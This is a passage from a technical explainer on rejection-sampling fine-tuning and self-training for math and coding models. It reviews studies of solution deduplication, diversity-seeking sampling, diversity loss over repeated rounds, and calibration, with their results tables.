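A developer can instead keep a set of distinct solutions and control their influence through the training loss. *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (Ni, Inala and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of doing this, using GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters that solved word problems by writing short Python programs. Each problem came with one reference program. The model kept sampling new programs during training, and any that computed the right answer were added to a set B for that problem.

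The simplest loss adds up the ordinary SFT loss over the set, −Σ log p(y), so every solution pulls equally hard. A second option is to maximise the marginal likelihood, meaning the total probability of all the known correct solutions. Its loss is −log Σ p(y). A tempered version has a parameter β between 0 and 1:

L = −(1/β) × log Σ p(y)^β, summed over y in B.

The gradient of this loss weights each solution y by p(y)^β divided by the sum of p(y′)^β over the whole set. At β = 1 this is the plain marginal likelihood, and the three routes above get weights of 80%, 16% and 4%. At β = 0.25 the weights are about 47%, 31% and 22%, and they become equal as β approaches 0.

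At the first step, the marginal likelihood weights the solutions just as first-correct data does, but its weights change as the model does. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each solution, a training step raises the score of the 0.40 route five times as much as that of the 0.08 route. This widens the gap and makes the next step even more lopsided. Training on a fixed first-correct dataset would eventually bring the model back to the dataset's proportions of 80%, 16% and 4%. The marginal likelihood has no such target, because it is at its maximum whenever the probabilities of the correct solutions add up to one, however unequal they are.

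On problems adapted from GSM8K, Ni and colleagues found that equal weights improved the small model's pass@100 the most. Marginal likelihood did worst, barely beating training on the reference program alone. It fell below that baseline when the set also contained partly correct programs, which were the openings of failed programs, cut off at the last point where the variables still matched a known solution. The tempered loss with β = 0.25 did no better than equal weights.

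Training on the extra solutions, with equal weights and partly correct programs included, raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 (the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 samples) from 35.5% to 44.5%. It did not improve pass@1, the share solved with a single sample. Of the trained model's samples, 30.5% were unique, compared with 20.8% for a model trained only on the reference programs.

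Tempering would do even less for long written solutions. In the earlier example, two solutions had total log-probabilities of −30 and −60. The marginal likelihood gives the first, shorter solution e^30 times the weight of the second. At β = 0.25 the ratio is still e^7.5, or about 1,800, so the shorter solution gets nearly all the weight either way.

Equal weights can increase the influence of accidental programs. In the example of one proper program and twenty accidental ones, the accidental programs would get 95% of the weight, compared with 75% when the weights follow probability. Ni and colleagues could use equal weights with little risk because such programs were rare in their data. They inspected 100 problems by hand and found accidental solutions for only three.

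### Distinct equations on grade-school problems

In the best-known experiment on deduplication, Yuan and colleagues took 100 samples per GSM8K problem and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. The samples came from five LLaMA models, each first fine-tuned on the roughly 7,500 human-written solutions. When several correct solutions had the same list of equations, the researchers kept the one whose wording differed most from the other solutions kept for that problem. For the final training, they started again from the pretrained model and used the human and sampled solutions together.

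As a control, they repeated this with every correct sample, which gave about 400,000 examples instead of about 47,000. They also pooled the distinct solutions of the four smaller models into a dataset of 104,000 examples. The last four columns show accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

| Model | Correct per problem | Distinct per problem | Human solutions only | Plus own distinct | Plus own, all correct | Plus distinct from four models |
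|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% | 46.9% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% | not run | 56.5% |

Over the four models with both results, training on distinct solutions gave an average accuracy of 48.3%, and training on all correct solutions gave 47.7%. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 1,319 test problems. Deduplication was still useful, since it removed nearly nine tenths of the data without measurably lowering accuracy. But the result doesn't show that variety helps, because the more varied dataset was also much smaller. Testing the effect of variety would require datasets of the same size.

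The paper's detailed results come close to providing such a test, because they include scores for LLaMA-7B on fractions of the repetitive data. If those fractions are random subsets, they can be compared with sets of distinct solutions of similar size. One eighth of the repetitive data, or about 50,000 examples, gave 41.1%, against 41.7% for 47,000 distinct examples. About 25,000 examples from the repetitive data gave 38.3%, against 40.9% for 28,000 distinct ones. The distinct solutions scored higher both times, by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but this is only one model, and differences of this size could be chance.

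Drawing more samples also improved accuracy modestly at best. Increasing the samples per problem from 12 to 100 raised LLaMA-7B's distinct solutions from 2.2 to 5.25 per problem, but its accuracy only from 41.6% to 41.7%. The other three models gained 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points over the same range.

The 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 of 100 samples right and gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues explain that it had largely memorised the human solutions to these problems, so its samples mostly repeated calculations already in the training set. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased its distinct solutions to 4.77 per problem, still fewer than the smaller models produced. New solutions did help the model. Its accuracy rose to 56.5% when it was trained on the smaller models' solutions, and to 57.9% when its own were added.

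Pooling solutions from several models produced the largest gain in the study, taking LLaMA-7B from 41.7% to 49.3%. Dataset size doesn't explain this, because a quarter of the model's own repetitive data, about 100,000 examples, gave only 41.2%. The gain could come from variety, since the pool had 12.8 distinct solutions per problem, or from the three contributing models that were better than LLaMA-7B, since learning from a better model usually helps. The gains over each model's own distinct solutions fit the second explanation. They were 7.6 points for LLaMA-7B, the weakest contributor, about 3 for the two in the middle, and 0.6 for the strongest, which had no better model to learn from.

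All of these tests used GSM8K questions, the same kind as in training. They show that the models generalised to new questions of that kind, but did not test other kinds.

### What counts as a different solution?

Yuan and colleagues give five solutions to one problem that their rule treats as distinct. The problem asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. One solution divides 12 by 60 and multiplies the result by 50, and another reverses the order of the multiplication. A third converts 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour. The last two do the whole calculation in one line, one with brackets and one without. A teacher would probably see two methods. The researchers deliberately counted reordered equations as different because they wanted the model to learn that the order doesn't matter.

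The paper's second example shows that the rule can also keep faulty solutions. A German class has 8 students, and 8 more become interested, but a fourth of these drop out and 2 more people leave. After several more changes, the answer is 19. Only the first of the three printed solutions is sound. The second takes a fourth of all 16 students instead of the 8 newcomers, then forgets the 2 who left, and the two mistakes cancel out. The third also takes a fourth of all 16, later adds 10 students twice, and still arrives at 19. A wrong calculation nearly always produces a new list of equations, so a rule that keeps one solution for each distinct list will keep nearly every faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer.

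Ni and colleagues compared programs by their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its spacing and comments. They also rejected programs with more lines than the reference, to keep out padding such as multiplying a number by 1. In early experiments, leaving these trivial variants in made results much worse.

Neither method works well on long reasoning in ordinary prose, where two solutions can use the same idea but have almost no sentences in common. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes the usual alternatives, which are to count distinct n-grams (short sequences of words) or to convert each solution into a vector of numbers and measure how far apart the vectors are. Both mostly capture wording. To compare strategies, researchers have asked a language model to judge whether two correct solutions take the same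 approach, so the measure's accuracy depends on the model's judgement.

Developers can also use an easily computed proxy for how much solutions differ. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) grouped the candidate solutions to each hard training problem by source and length. They then took the solution that a trained verifier scored highest from each group in turn, up to four per problem. This guarantees a mix of long and short solutions, but two solutions of different lengths may still contain the same argument.

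### Asking the model for different approaches

All these rules choose among samples the model has already drawn, so they can't add an approach that none of those samples used. Gurung and colleagues instead changed the sampling by having the model list several approaches to a problem and then write one solution for each.

They elicited the approaches in two ways. Verbalized Sampling, which they adapted from earlier work, prompts the model for a list of approaches with an estimated probability for each. Their own method, GROOT, prompts the model to write a tree of the decisions involved, such as which algorithm and then which data structure to use, and to pick several different paths from root to leaf. Any two paths must diverge at some decision that the model identified as important.

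The model then receives each approach as a hidden instruction and has to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. A filter removes any solution that mentions the instruction. As in STaR's rationalization, the training example contains only the original problem and the solution. With four solutions per problem, the extra planning call means the method uses about 1.25 times as much compute.

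The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming. The researchers drew 64 independent solutions to each problem and kept only "frontier" problems, which the model had solved at most twice. This left 1,833 training problems from the Cobalt collection. Each method then made four attempts at each problem. Independent sampling solved 42 problems, Verbalized Sampling produced 194 correct solutions, and GROOT produced 220 correct solutions covering 155 problems.

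The table shows average results on frontier problems across two benchmarks outside the training data, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. "Hot" samples were drawn at temperature 1.5.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Correct examples | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 44 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 independent samples per problem | 749 | 0.2% | 6.5% |
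| 64 independent samples, hot | 1,080 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 220 | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 194 | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect ones only | 0 | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples, incorrect ones only | 0 | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Neither the amount of correct data nor the number of problems covered can explain this large gap. Sampling 64 solutions per problem at high temperature produced about five times as many correct examples as GROOT and covered 379 problems, yet the resulting model did half as well.

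The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where training only on failed solutions with varied approaches beat training on correct independent ones. The incorrect sets were much larger, since four attempts at 1,833 problems leave roughly 7,000 failures. But independent sampling with the same budget leaves just as many failures, and a model trained on those reached only 5.5%. Something about the GROOT and Verbalized Sampling solutions must therefore be useful, whether or not the final program works. Training on the correct ones still scored about 3 points higher than training on the incorrect ones.

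Gurung and colleagues conclude that the variety of approaches is what helps, but their figures leave room for doubt. GROOT's 220 correct examples cover 155 problems, so at least 90 of those problems have only one correct solution. The trained model therefore rarely saw two different correct solutions to the same problem, which a deduplication rule is meant to provide. Doubling the budget to eight approaches per problem should have supplied more such pairs, but pass@64 fell to 14.7% for GROOT and 15.9% for Verbalized Sampling.

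Another possible cause is that these models write much more, since longer reasoning often helps on hard problems. In a check on the training problems, 28% of outputs from the model trained on GROOT data and 33% from the model trained on Verbalized Sampling data ran past 8,000 tokens, compared with 3% from the model trained on four independent samples. The comparison also mixes the effects of planning before solving and using a different plan each time, because the independent samples had neither a plan nor a hidden instruction behind them. Having the model write four solutions to a single plan for each problem would separate these effects.

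### Own samples against a much larger teacher's

Gurung and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B, a model with nearly sixty times as many parameters, write the training solutions. Models trained on its output wrote longer answers, so the researchers raised the output limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for this comparison. The scores are pass@64 on frontier problems, with four samples per training problem.

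| Sampling method | Two outside benchmarks, own samples | Two outside benchmarks, teacher's samples | Cobalt test set, own samples | Cobalt test set, teacher's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 13.4% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| GROOT | 20.1% | 17.8% | 39.5% | 40.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 22.8% | 17.7% | 40.3% | 39.4% |

On the outside benchmarks, the small model learned more from its own varied solutions than from the large model's independent ones. On new problems from the training collection, the two worked equally well. The paper also claims that even incorrect varied solutions work better than the large model's. This holds on the outside benchmarks at the 8,000-token limit, where training on the two incorrect sets gave 12.8% and 14.8%, compared with 12.4% for the large model's solutions. On Cobalt, however, the large model's solutions gave 36.5%, compared with 26.4% and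 29.1% for the incorrect sets.

A repeat with a different 4-billion-parameter model, Nemotron3-Nano, supports part of this. GROOT and Verbalized Sampling again gave the best results on the outside benchmarks, at 19.9% and 20.8%. Independent sampling gave 8.8% with four samples per problem, 14.9% with eight and 11.9% with 64. More data should not make scores rise and then fall, and each Nemotron model was trained only once, so chance probably accounts for several points. This time a larger teacher from the same family also improved the varied data, raising Verbalized Sampling to 27.4%, so a model's own samples are not always the best source.

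### What the choice of hard problems leaves open

The frontier problems were chosen because independent sampling almost always fails on them. This puts independent sampling at a disadvantage and leaves it with 44 training examples at the smallest budget. The test problems were also chosen because the untrained model failed on them, so a model that fails on different problems would score higher than the untrained one on this set, even if it were no better overall.

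On the complete test sets, average pass@64 across the two outside benchmarks rose from 34.3% to 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with Verbalized Sampling. Average pass@1 fell slightly, from 21.8% to 20.6% and 20.9% respectively, so neither method would have helped a developer whose users get one answer per question. Much of the pass@64 improvement was on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest OJBench problems, the untrained model solved 2.0% within 64 attempts, and the trained models solved 2.4% and 2.3%.

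A second task in the paper avoids most of these objections. The model reads a summary of a novel so far and plans the next passage of about 200 words. A plan scores well if it makes the novel's real next passage easier for the untrained model to predict. Nobody filtered the passages by difficulty, and the training sets were closer in size, with 952 good plans from independent sampling, 1,349 from GROOT and 1,388 from Verbalized Sampling. At test time, a model succeeded on a passage if any of its 32 plans improved the prediction by at least 10%. The untrained model succeeded on 9.5% of passages, compared with 9.7% after training on independent samples, 15.0% after training on GROOT samples and 16.6% after training on Verbalized Sampling samples.

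The researchers also trained a model on the worst GROOT plans, this time with the same number of examples. Within eight plans, that model reached the 10% mark on 7.5% of passages, compared with 10.6% for the best GROOT plans and 6.8% for the best independent ones. The advantage of bad but varied plans over good independent ones is much smaller here than in programming.

### More answers or more questions?

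When a dataset's size is fixed, keeping more solutions per question leaves room for fewer questions. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write one, four or sixteen answers per question, kept each dataset at 31,600 examples, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each.

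For science questions, the average score over eight benchmarks was 35.5% with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 35.7% with sixteen. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so these scores are effectively equal. When the researchers removed repeated questions first, the scores were 35.0%, 35.8% and 36.2%. For mathematics, four answers per question did best and sixteen came second. The final dataset used sixteen in every subject because that produces more training examples from a limited supply of good questions.

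Guha and colleagues used ordinary independent samples, not selected for diversity, and found that sixteen per question were about as useful as one answer each to up to sixteen times as many questions. Gurung and colleagues found that more samples per problem barely helped, and they note the disagreement. The two results may be compatible, because Guha and colleagues kept the dataset the same size. Their result shows that extra answers can replace extra questions, not that adding answers to a fixed set of questions improves the model. Their answers also came from a far stronger model, so even the sixteenth answer may have contained something new to the student. A model's own sixteenth sample is more likely to repeat what it already does, as happened with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

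### Turning variety into better answers

Much of the evidence for variety comes from pass@k, which has two weaknesses. First, it rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if its solutions become no more varied. In the frontier experiments, pass@1 also rose, from 0.2% to as much as 1.8%, so some of the gain in pass@64 comes from higher accuracy. Second, a correct solution among 64 is useful only to someone who can identify it.

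Picking out a correct answer from several attempts is easy with unit tests or a proof checker. Without such a check it can be very hard, as Yue and Qu show for geometry. Their model, trained on the mix of long and short solutions described above, attempted 441 hard problems 16 times each. At least one answer was right on 68.9% of the problems, while a single attempt was right 24.2% of the time. A vote weighted by a trained verifier's scores gave the right answer on only 38.0%. When just one of the 16 answers was right, the vote selected it 4.9% of the time. Going from eight attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by nearly 9 percentage points, but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

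Unusual approaches tend to produce these rare correct answers, which a vote discards. Gurung and colleagues tried a method that doesn't rely on counting. The model writes 16 candidate programs, then repeatedly reads four of them and writes a new one, for ten rounds, without running any tests. On the complete LiveCodeBench test set, this raised accuracy from 34.2% to 39.9% for the untrained model, from 34.7% to 42.5% for the model trained on high-temperature independent samples, and from 33.4% to 45.1% for the model trained with Verbalized Sampling. The Verbalized Sampling model was slightly less accurate than the others on a single attempt but the most accurate after combining its attempts. The pattern was weaker with Nemotron. Verbalized Sampling came first on LiveCodeBench, but a model trained on eight independent samples per problem came first on the other two benchmarks.

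## What does repeated selection do to the model's diversity?

Over several rounds of RFT, a model usually becomes more accurate while its correct solutions become more alike. This narrowing comes from keeping only a few solutions per prompt, sampling at low temperatures, ranking solutions and training for too long on the same text. The correctness filter alone doesn't explain it, because filtering leaves the relative odds of the correct solutions unchanged. The amount of narrowing varies a lot between runs. In some published runs, pass@k rose and then held steady, while in at least one long run it rose and then fell most of the way back.

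### Why a perfect fit would lose nothing

In the bakery problem, the correct-only distribution p+ is 60% multiplication, 20% repeated addition and 20% tray by tray. If training reproduced p+ exactly, the new model would always answer correctly and would use the three methods in those proportions. A second round of sampling and filtering would remove no outputs, so the model would stay the same.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that RFT does aim at this target. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, p+ is the closest to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and depends on the order in which one compares them. RFT minimises the "forward" version, where π is the model in training:

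KL(p+ ‖ π) = Σ p+(y) log p+(y) − Σ p+(y) log π(y).

The first sum doesn't depend on π. The second, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss on completions drawn from p+. Lowering the SFT loss on correct samples therefore lowers the forward KL.

The order matters because it determines which errors are penalised most. Suppose one model of the bakery problem always multiplies and is always right. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives no probability to two methods that p+ contains, but its reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p+), is only 0.51. A second model keeps all three methods in proportion but gets 10% of its answers wrong. Its forward KL is 0.11 and its reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL therefore penalises forgetting a method far more than giving some wrong answers. RL with a correctness reward and a penalty for leaving the original model minimises a softened form of the reverse KL, which penalises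 forgetting less.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Minimising the forward KL raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 61.8% and pass@256 from 86.5% to 88.0%. GRPO, a common RL method, raised pass@1 to 70.0% but lowered pass@256 to 81.0%. The 1.5-point rise in pass@256 is only three theorems, so it is safer to conclude that minimising the forward KL did not reduce coverage. It did make the proofs slightly less varied. The entropy of the lemmas they used, which is higher when proofs draw on many lemmas evenly, fell from 4.14 to 3.90, and to 2.60 under GRPO.

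This training procedure differs slightly from RFT. It draws fresh samples from the current model throughout training and reweights them towards the original model's p+, whereas RFT makes many passes over a fixed pool, which a model can overfit, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out. The experiment suggests that the objective itself does little harm to diversity, so larger losses must come from how developers approximate it.

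### How small samples lose solutions

Let H be the chance that two correct completions use different methods. For the bakery problem, H = 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56. Suppose the developer keeps n correct completions for this prompt, and the trained model uses each method in exactly the same proportion as those n completions do.

Drawing two completions from the new model is then like picking two of the n kept ones at random, with replacement. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same kept completion and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability H. The expected new value is therefore (1 − 1/n) × H, and after t rounds

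E[H_t] = H_0 × (1 − 1/n)^t.

With one kept completion per prompt, H is zero after one round. After three rounds, H falls to 42% of its starting value with four kept completions (from 0.56 to 0.24 in the bakery problem) and to 90% with thirty. If the developer keeps every correct sample, hard prompts lose variety fastest because they produce the fewest correct samples.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, takes this formula from population genetics, where it describes how gene variants disappear by chance from a small population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel for language models trained on their own text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds a similar loss in a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to its own samples. As the refitting continues, the probability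 that the variance has fallen below any given threshold approaches 100%.

For RFT, the formula gives an idealised upper limit on how much diversity sampling alone can remove. Chance losses don't favour any method, so the expected share of each method stays the same. Across 1,000 prompts like the bakery problem, a first-correct dataset would contain about 600 solutions that multiply and 200 of each other kind. The model would lose all its variety only if it memorised the one solution it saw for each prompt, but real models share features across prompts. A model that treated all 1,000 prompts as the same problem would in effect have n = 1,000 and would lose 0.3% of H over three rounds.

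Trained networks can also depart from the formula for reasons other than sampling. In Gilestro's experiments, small networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items that had never appeared in their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. It went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of each generation's training data was real.

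The same theory predicts how much diversity remains when each round adds samples from a source that never changes. If m such samples are added to a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's level, which is 67% for one sample and 95% for ten. This level depends on the number of added samples, not their share of the dataset. In RFT, the source could be correct solutions saved from the original model. With one saved solution and one new one per prompt, Gilestro's full formula gives 50% of the source's diversity, compared with zero for the new one alone. Nobody seems to have tested this in RFT.

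Keeping more solutions may help accuracy too. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) derives a lower bound on the next model's performance that rises with the number of questions and the number of answers sampled per question.

### What shifts the odds in one direction

Sampling at low temperature favours common solutions in every round. Suppose a single token decides between methods A and B, and the model gives them 75% and 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. Sampling at temperature 0.7 increases those odds to 4.8 to 1 (3^(1/0.7)). If the model learns the new odds each round and the developer keeps sampling at 0.7, A's share grows to 83%, 90% and then 96% over three rounds. Unlike losses of diversity due to chance, these losses add up across prompts, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce them.

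Ranking rules can reduce diversity even faster. Suppose one method accounts for 20% of correct solutions, and its solutions are always the shortest. If the developer keeps the shortest of four correct samples for each prompt, the method's share rises to 59% after one round and 97% after two. Keeping one of each distinct solution counteracts this loss of diversity.

Overfitting to the kept solutions, as described earlier, also narrows the model within a single round.

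Restarting from the original model each round partly protects diversity. A short fine-tuning run doesn't fully fit the model to its data, so some of the original model's habits survive, but the new data still comes from the latest model. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prefer to continue training the latest model because they consider restarting impractical for large datasets that arrive as a stream.

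### Pass@1 and pass@k over several rounds

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a setup close to the extreme case, with one correct solution per question in each round. They sampled ten solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.8, discarded the wrong ones and trained the latest model for one pass on 2,000 examples. Each round's dataset replaced the previous one. The table shows results on 500 GSM8K test questions for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

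| Rounds completed | 2B model, pass@1 | 2B model, pass@20 | 9B model, pass@1 | 9B model, pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 57.6%* | 83.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |

The asterisk marks the smaller model's score after a fourth round, which the larger model didn't have. After three rounds, the smaller model scored 56.9%, with the same pass@20.

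Pass@20 rose and then stayed level, although under the drift formula each model would have had only one solution left per question after the first round. Some of the early gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the test counted correct answers in the wrong format as errors. After the first round, the 2B model gained another 5 points in pass@1 but almost nothing in pass@20, so it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Costello and colleagues say that the outputs became less varied, but they report no measurement of this.

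The programming results are similar but noisier. On 140 CodeContests problems, the 2B model solved 8 within 50 attempts before training, then 10, 13, 13 and 11 after successive rounds. Its pass@1 rose from 0.90% to 1.14%.

They also compared self-generated solutions with human ones in a single round. Training the 2B model on 6,000 of its own solutions gave a pass@1 of 51.6% and a pass@20 of 81.0%. Training it on 6,000 human solutions gave 44.0% and 85.6%. The model trained on human solutions was less reliable on a single attempt but solved more problems within 20 attempts, perhaps because the human solutions included methods that the model rarely used.

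Zeng and colleagues trained for longer and found a clearer decline in diversity. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the human solutions in MATH, then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each. In every round, they drew 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1.0 and trained the latest model on the correct ones. They tracked accuracy, the share of distinct equations among correct solutions, and how often 32 samples contained at least a given number of different correct solutions.

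Accuracy kept rising, though by less each time, while the share of distinct equations fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions rose at first and then declined. By the end, the chance of finding at least one correct solution was close to that of a model trained only on the human solutions. The two studies differ in model, problems, selection rule and amount of training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. But Mistral, trained for nine rounds on every correct sample, had far more opportunity to overfit than the Gemma models, which were trained for a few single passes over 2,000 examples.

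Diversity declined less when Zeng and colleagues added a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and judged each solution by its worst step. They suspect that checking only the final answer selects similar lines of reasoning. That check can't do so by itself, since it treats all correct solutions alike. The step scores may instead have removed flawed but common solutions, or changed how much data each problem supplied.

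A single round can leave diversity almost unchanged. As a control in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five of its own independent samples per programming problem, with no correctness filter. By the drift formula, this should remove a fifth of the variety. The structural difference between passing programs, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.072 to 0.043 on one benchmark but rose from 0.051 to 0.058 and from 0.057 to 0.073 on the other two. Pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. They prompted the model for diverse solutions when sampling, which may have offset some of the loss.

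### Using a correct solution as a hint

In Tan and Hong's hint method, a copy of the model reads a correct solution, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) proves that a closely related method can reduce diversity even if training works perfectly.

Here the hint, called a demonstration, is chosen at random from the model's correct completions. The copy of the model that receives it, called the teacher, is slowly updated during training. When the demonstration solves the problem by multiplying, the teacher gives more probability to multiplication. Common methods supply most of the demonstrations, so they also get most of this increase in probability.

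For two correct completions y_1 and y_2 whose original odds are k to 1, the odds after ideal training are

k × exp[(D_1 − D_2) / (1 + β)].

D_i is the average amount by which a demonstration raises the log-probability of y_i. The parameter β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the model has two solutions, A at 75% and B at 25%. The teacher gives A a probability of 90% after reading A and 30% after reading B. The ordinary average of these predictions is still 75% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3), but this training minimises the reverse KL, which leads to a geometric average. With β = 0, that raises the odds of A from 3:1 to 4.2:1, and its share to 81%. For RFT on the same randomly chosen demonstrations, the target would be 75%. The bias therefore comes from using the solution as a hint, even when the rule for choosing it is unbiased.

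Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several routes, some short and some long. The hint-trained model had good pass@1, but further attempts rarely solved additional problems. It failed completely on a test set where the researchers had cut the routes to one of the two targets, so relying on one habitual route no longer worked. The model trained with GRPO used more kinds of route, though still relatively few.

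On multiple-choice science questions, the hint-trained model again had better pass@1 than the GRPO model and a flatter pass@k curve. The flatter curve is weaker evidence of lost ability here, because a model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. A steep curve may therefore reflect guessing as much as a range of useful approaches.

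### Does the model become overconfident?

A model trained only on correct solutions might also become worse at recognizing when it is wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that methods like STaR make models overconfident. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the relative probability of "yes" as its confidence. When a well-calibrated model has 80% confidence in its answers, 80% of them are correct. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

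The experiments ran for three rounds on MATH. The proposed remedy, EpiCaR, also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each of its attempts is correct, including the wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, STaR | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, STaR | Calibration error, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
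| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR made calibration much worse in one model, slightly worse in two and slightly better in three, so these results don't show that it generally harms calibration. The Llama models are a poor test of what successful self-training does, because STaR barely changed their accuracy. Even in the worst case, Qwen-3-4B, the effect depended on the questions. STaR reduced that model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, which was not in the training data.

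On MATH, all six models' confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better with EpiCaR than with STaR. The confidence levels themselves were less reliable, and EpiCaR increased the calibration error of the two smallest models. Yeom and colleagues also used confidence to weight votes among several answers, which depends more on good ranking than on exact confidence levels. For the 8-billion-parameter models, ten weighted votes with EpiCaR matched thirty votes with STaR.

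### Are the missing solutions gone?

A model may still be able to find a solution that has stopped appearing in its samples. Hou and Tang (2026) test this in *Many Solutions, One Answer* with logic puzzles that have exactly two, four or six valid answers. They sampled each puzzle 32 times to find the model's default answer, then added facts that left only one of the valid answers and checked whether the model could find it.

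The default answer made up 64.4% of Olmo 3 7B Think's valid outputs after supervised fine-tuning, 70.2% after it was then trained on preferences between pairs of outputs, and 70.1% after RL with a correctness check. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid answers, the most common one would have made up about 39%. When given the added facts, the model found the intended answer in more than 99% of attempts at every stage.

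Much of the concentration was therefore already present after supervised fine-tuning, and RL didn't clearly change it further. The 6-point rise after preference training is hard to interpret because the default system prompt changed at the same time. Hou and Tang had no checkpoint from before fine-tuning, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the concentration. Their study also doesn't isolate the effect of training on a model's own outputs.

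The added facts make the puzzles easier, so success with them doesn't prove that the model considered those answers the first time. It does suggest that a model can sample a solution less often without losing the ability to produce it. For RFT, though, this distinction matters less than it seems, because a solution that is never sampled can't enter the next dataset.

The three main models in the study often gave the same default answers as a simple search that fills in the most constrained item first and tries values in the order listed. Shuffling the puzzle's labels and facts between requests spread the answers much more evenly, while the share of valid outputs changed by less than 3 percentage points. Telling the models to choose at random had almost no effect. An RFT developer could shuffle prompts the same way while collecting samples and translate the answers back before training, although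 Hou and Tang changed only the prompts and did not train any models.

### Training for coverage

*Don't Repeat Yourself* trains the model directly to produce varied solutions. The model writes five solutions to each programming problem in sequence, each time with its earlier solutions in the prompt and an instruction to use a different approach. Fithian and colleagues then delete the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tune the model on each solution as if the model had written it independently. The basic method does not filter solutions for correctness.

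| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

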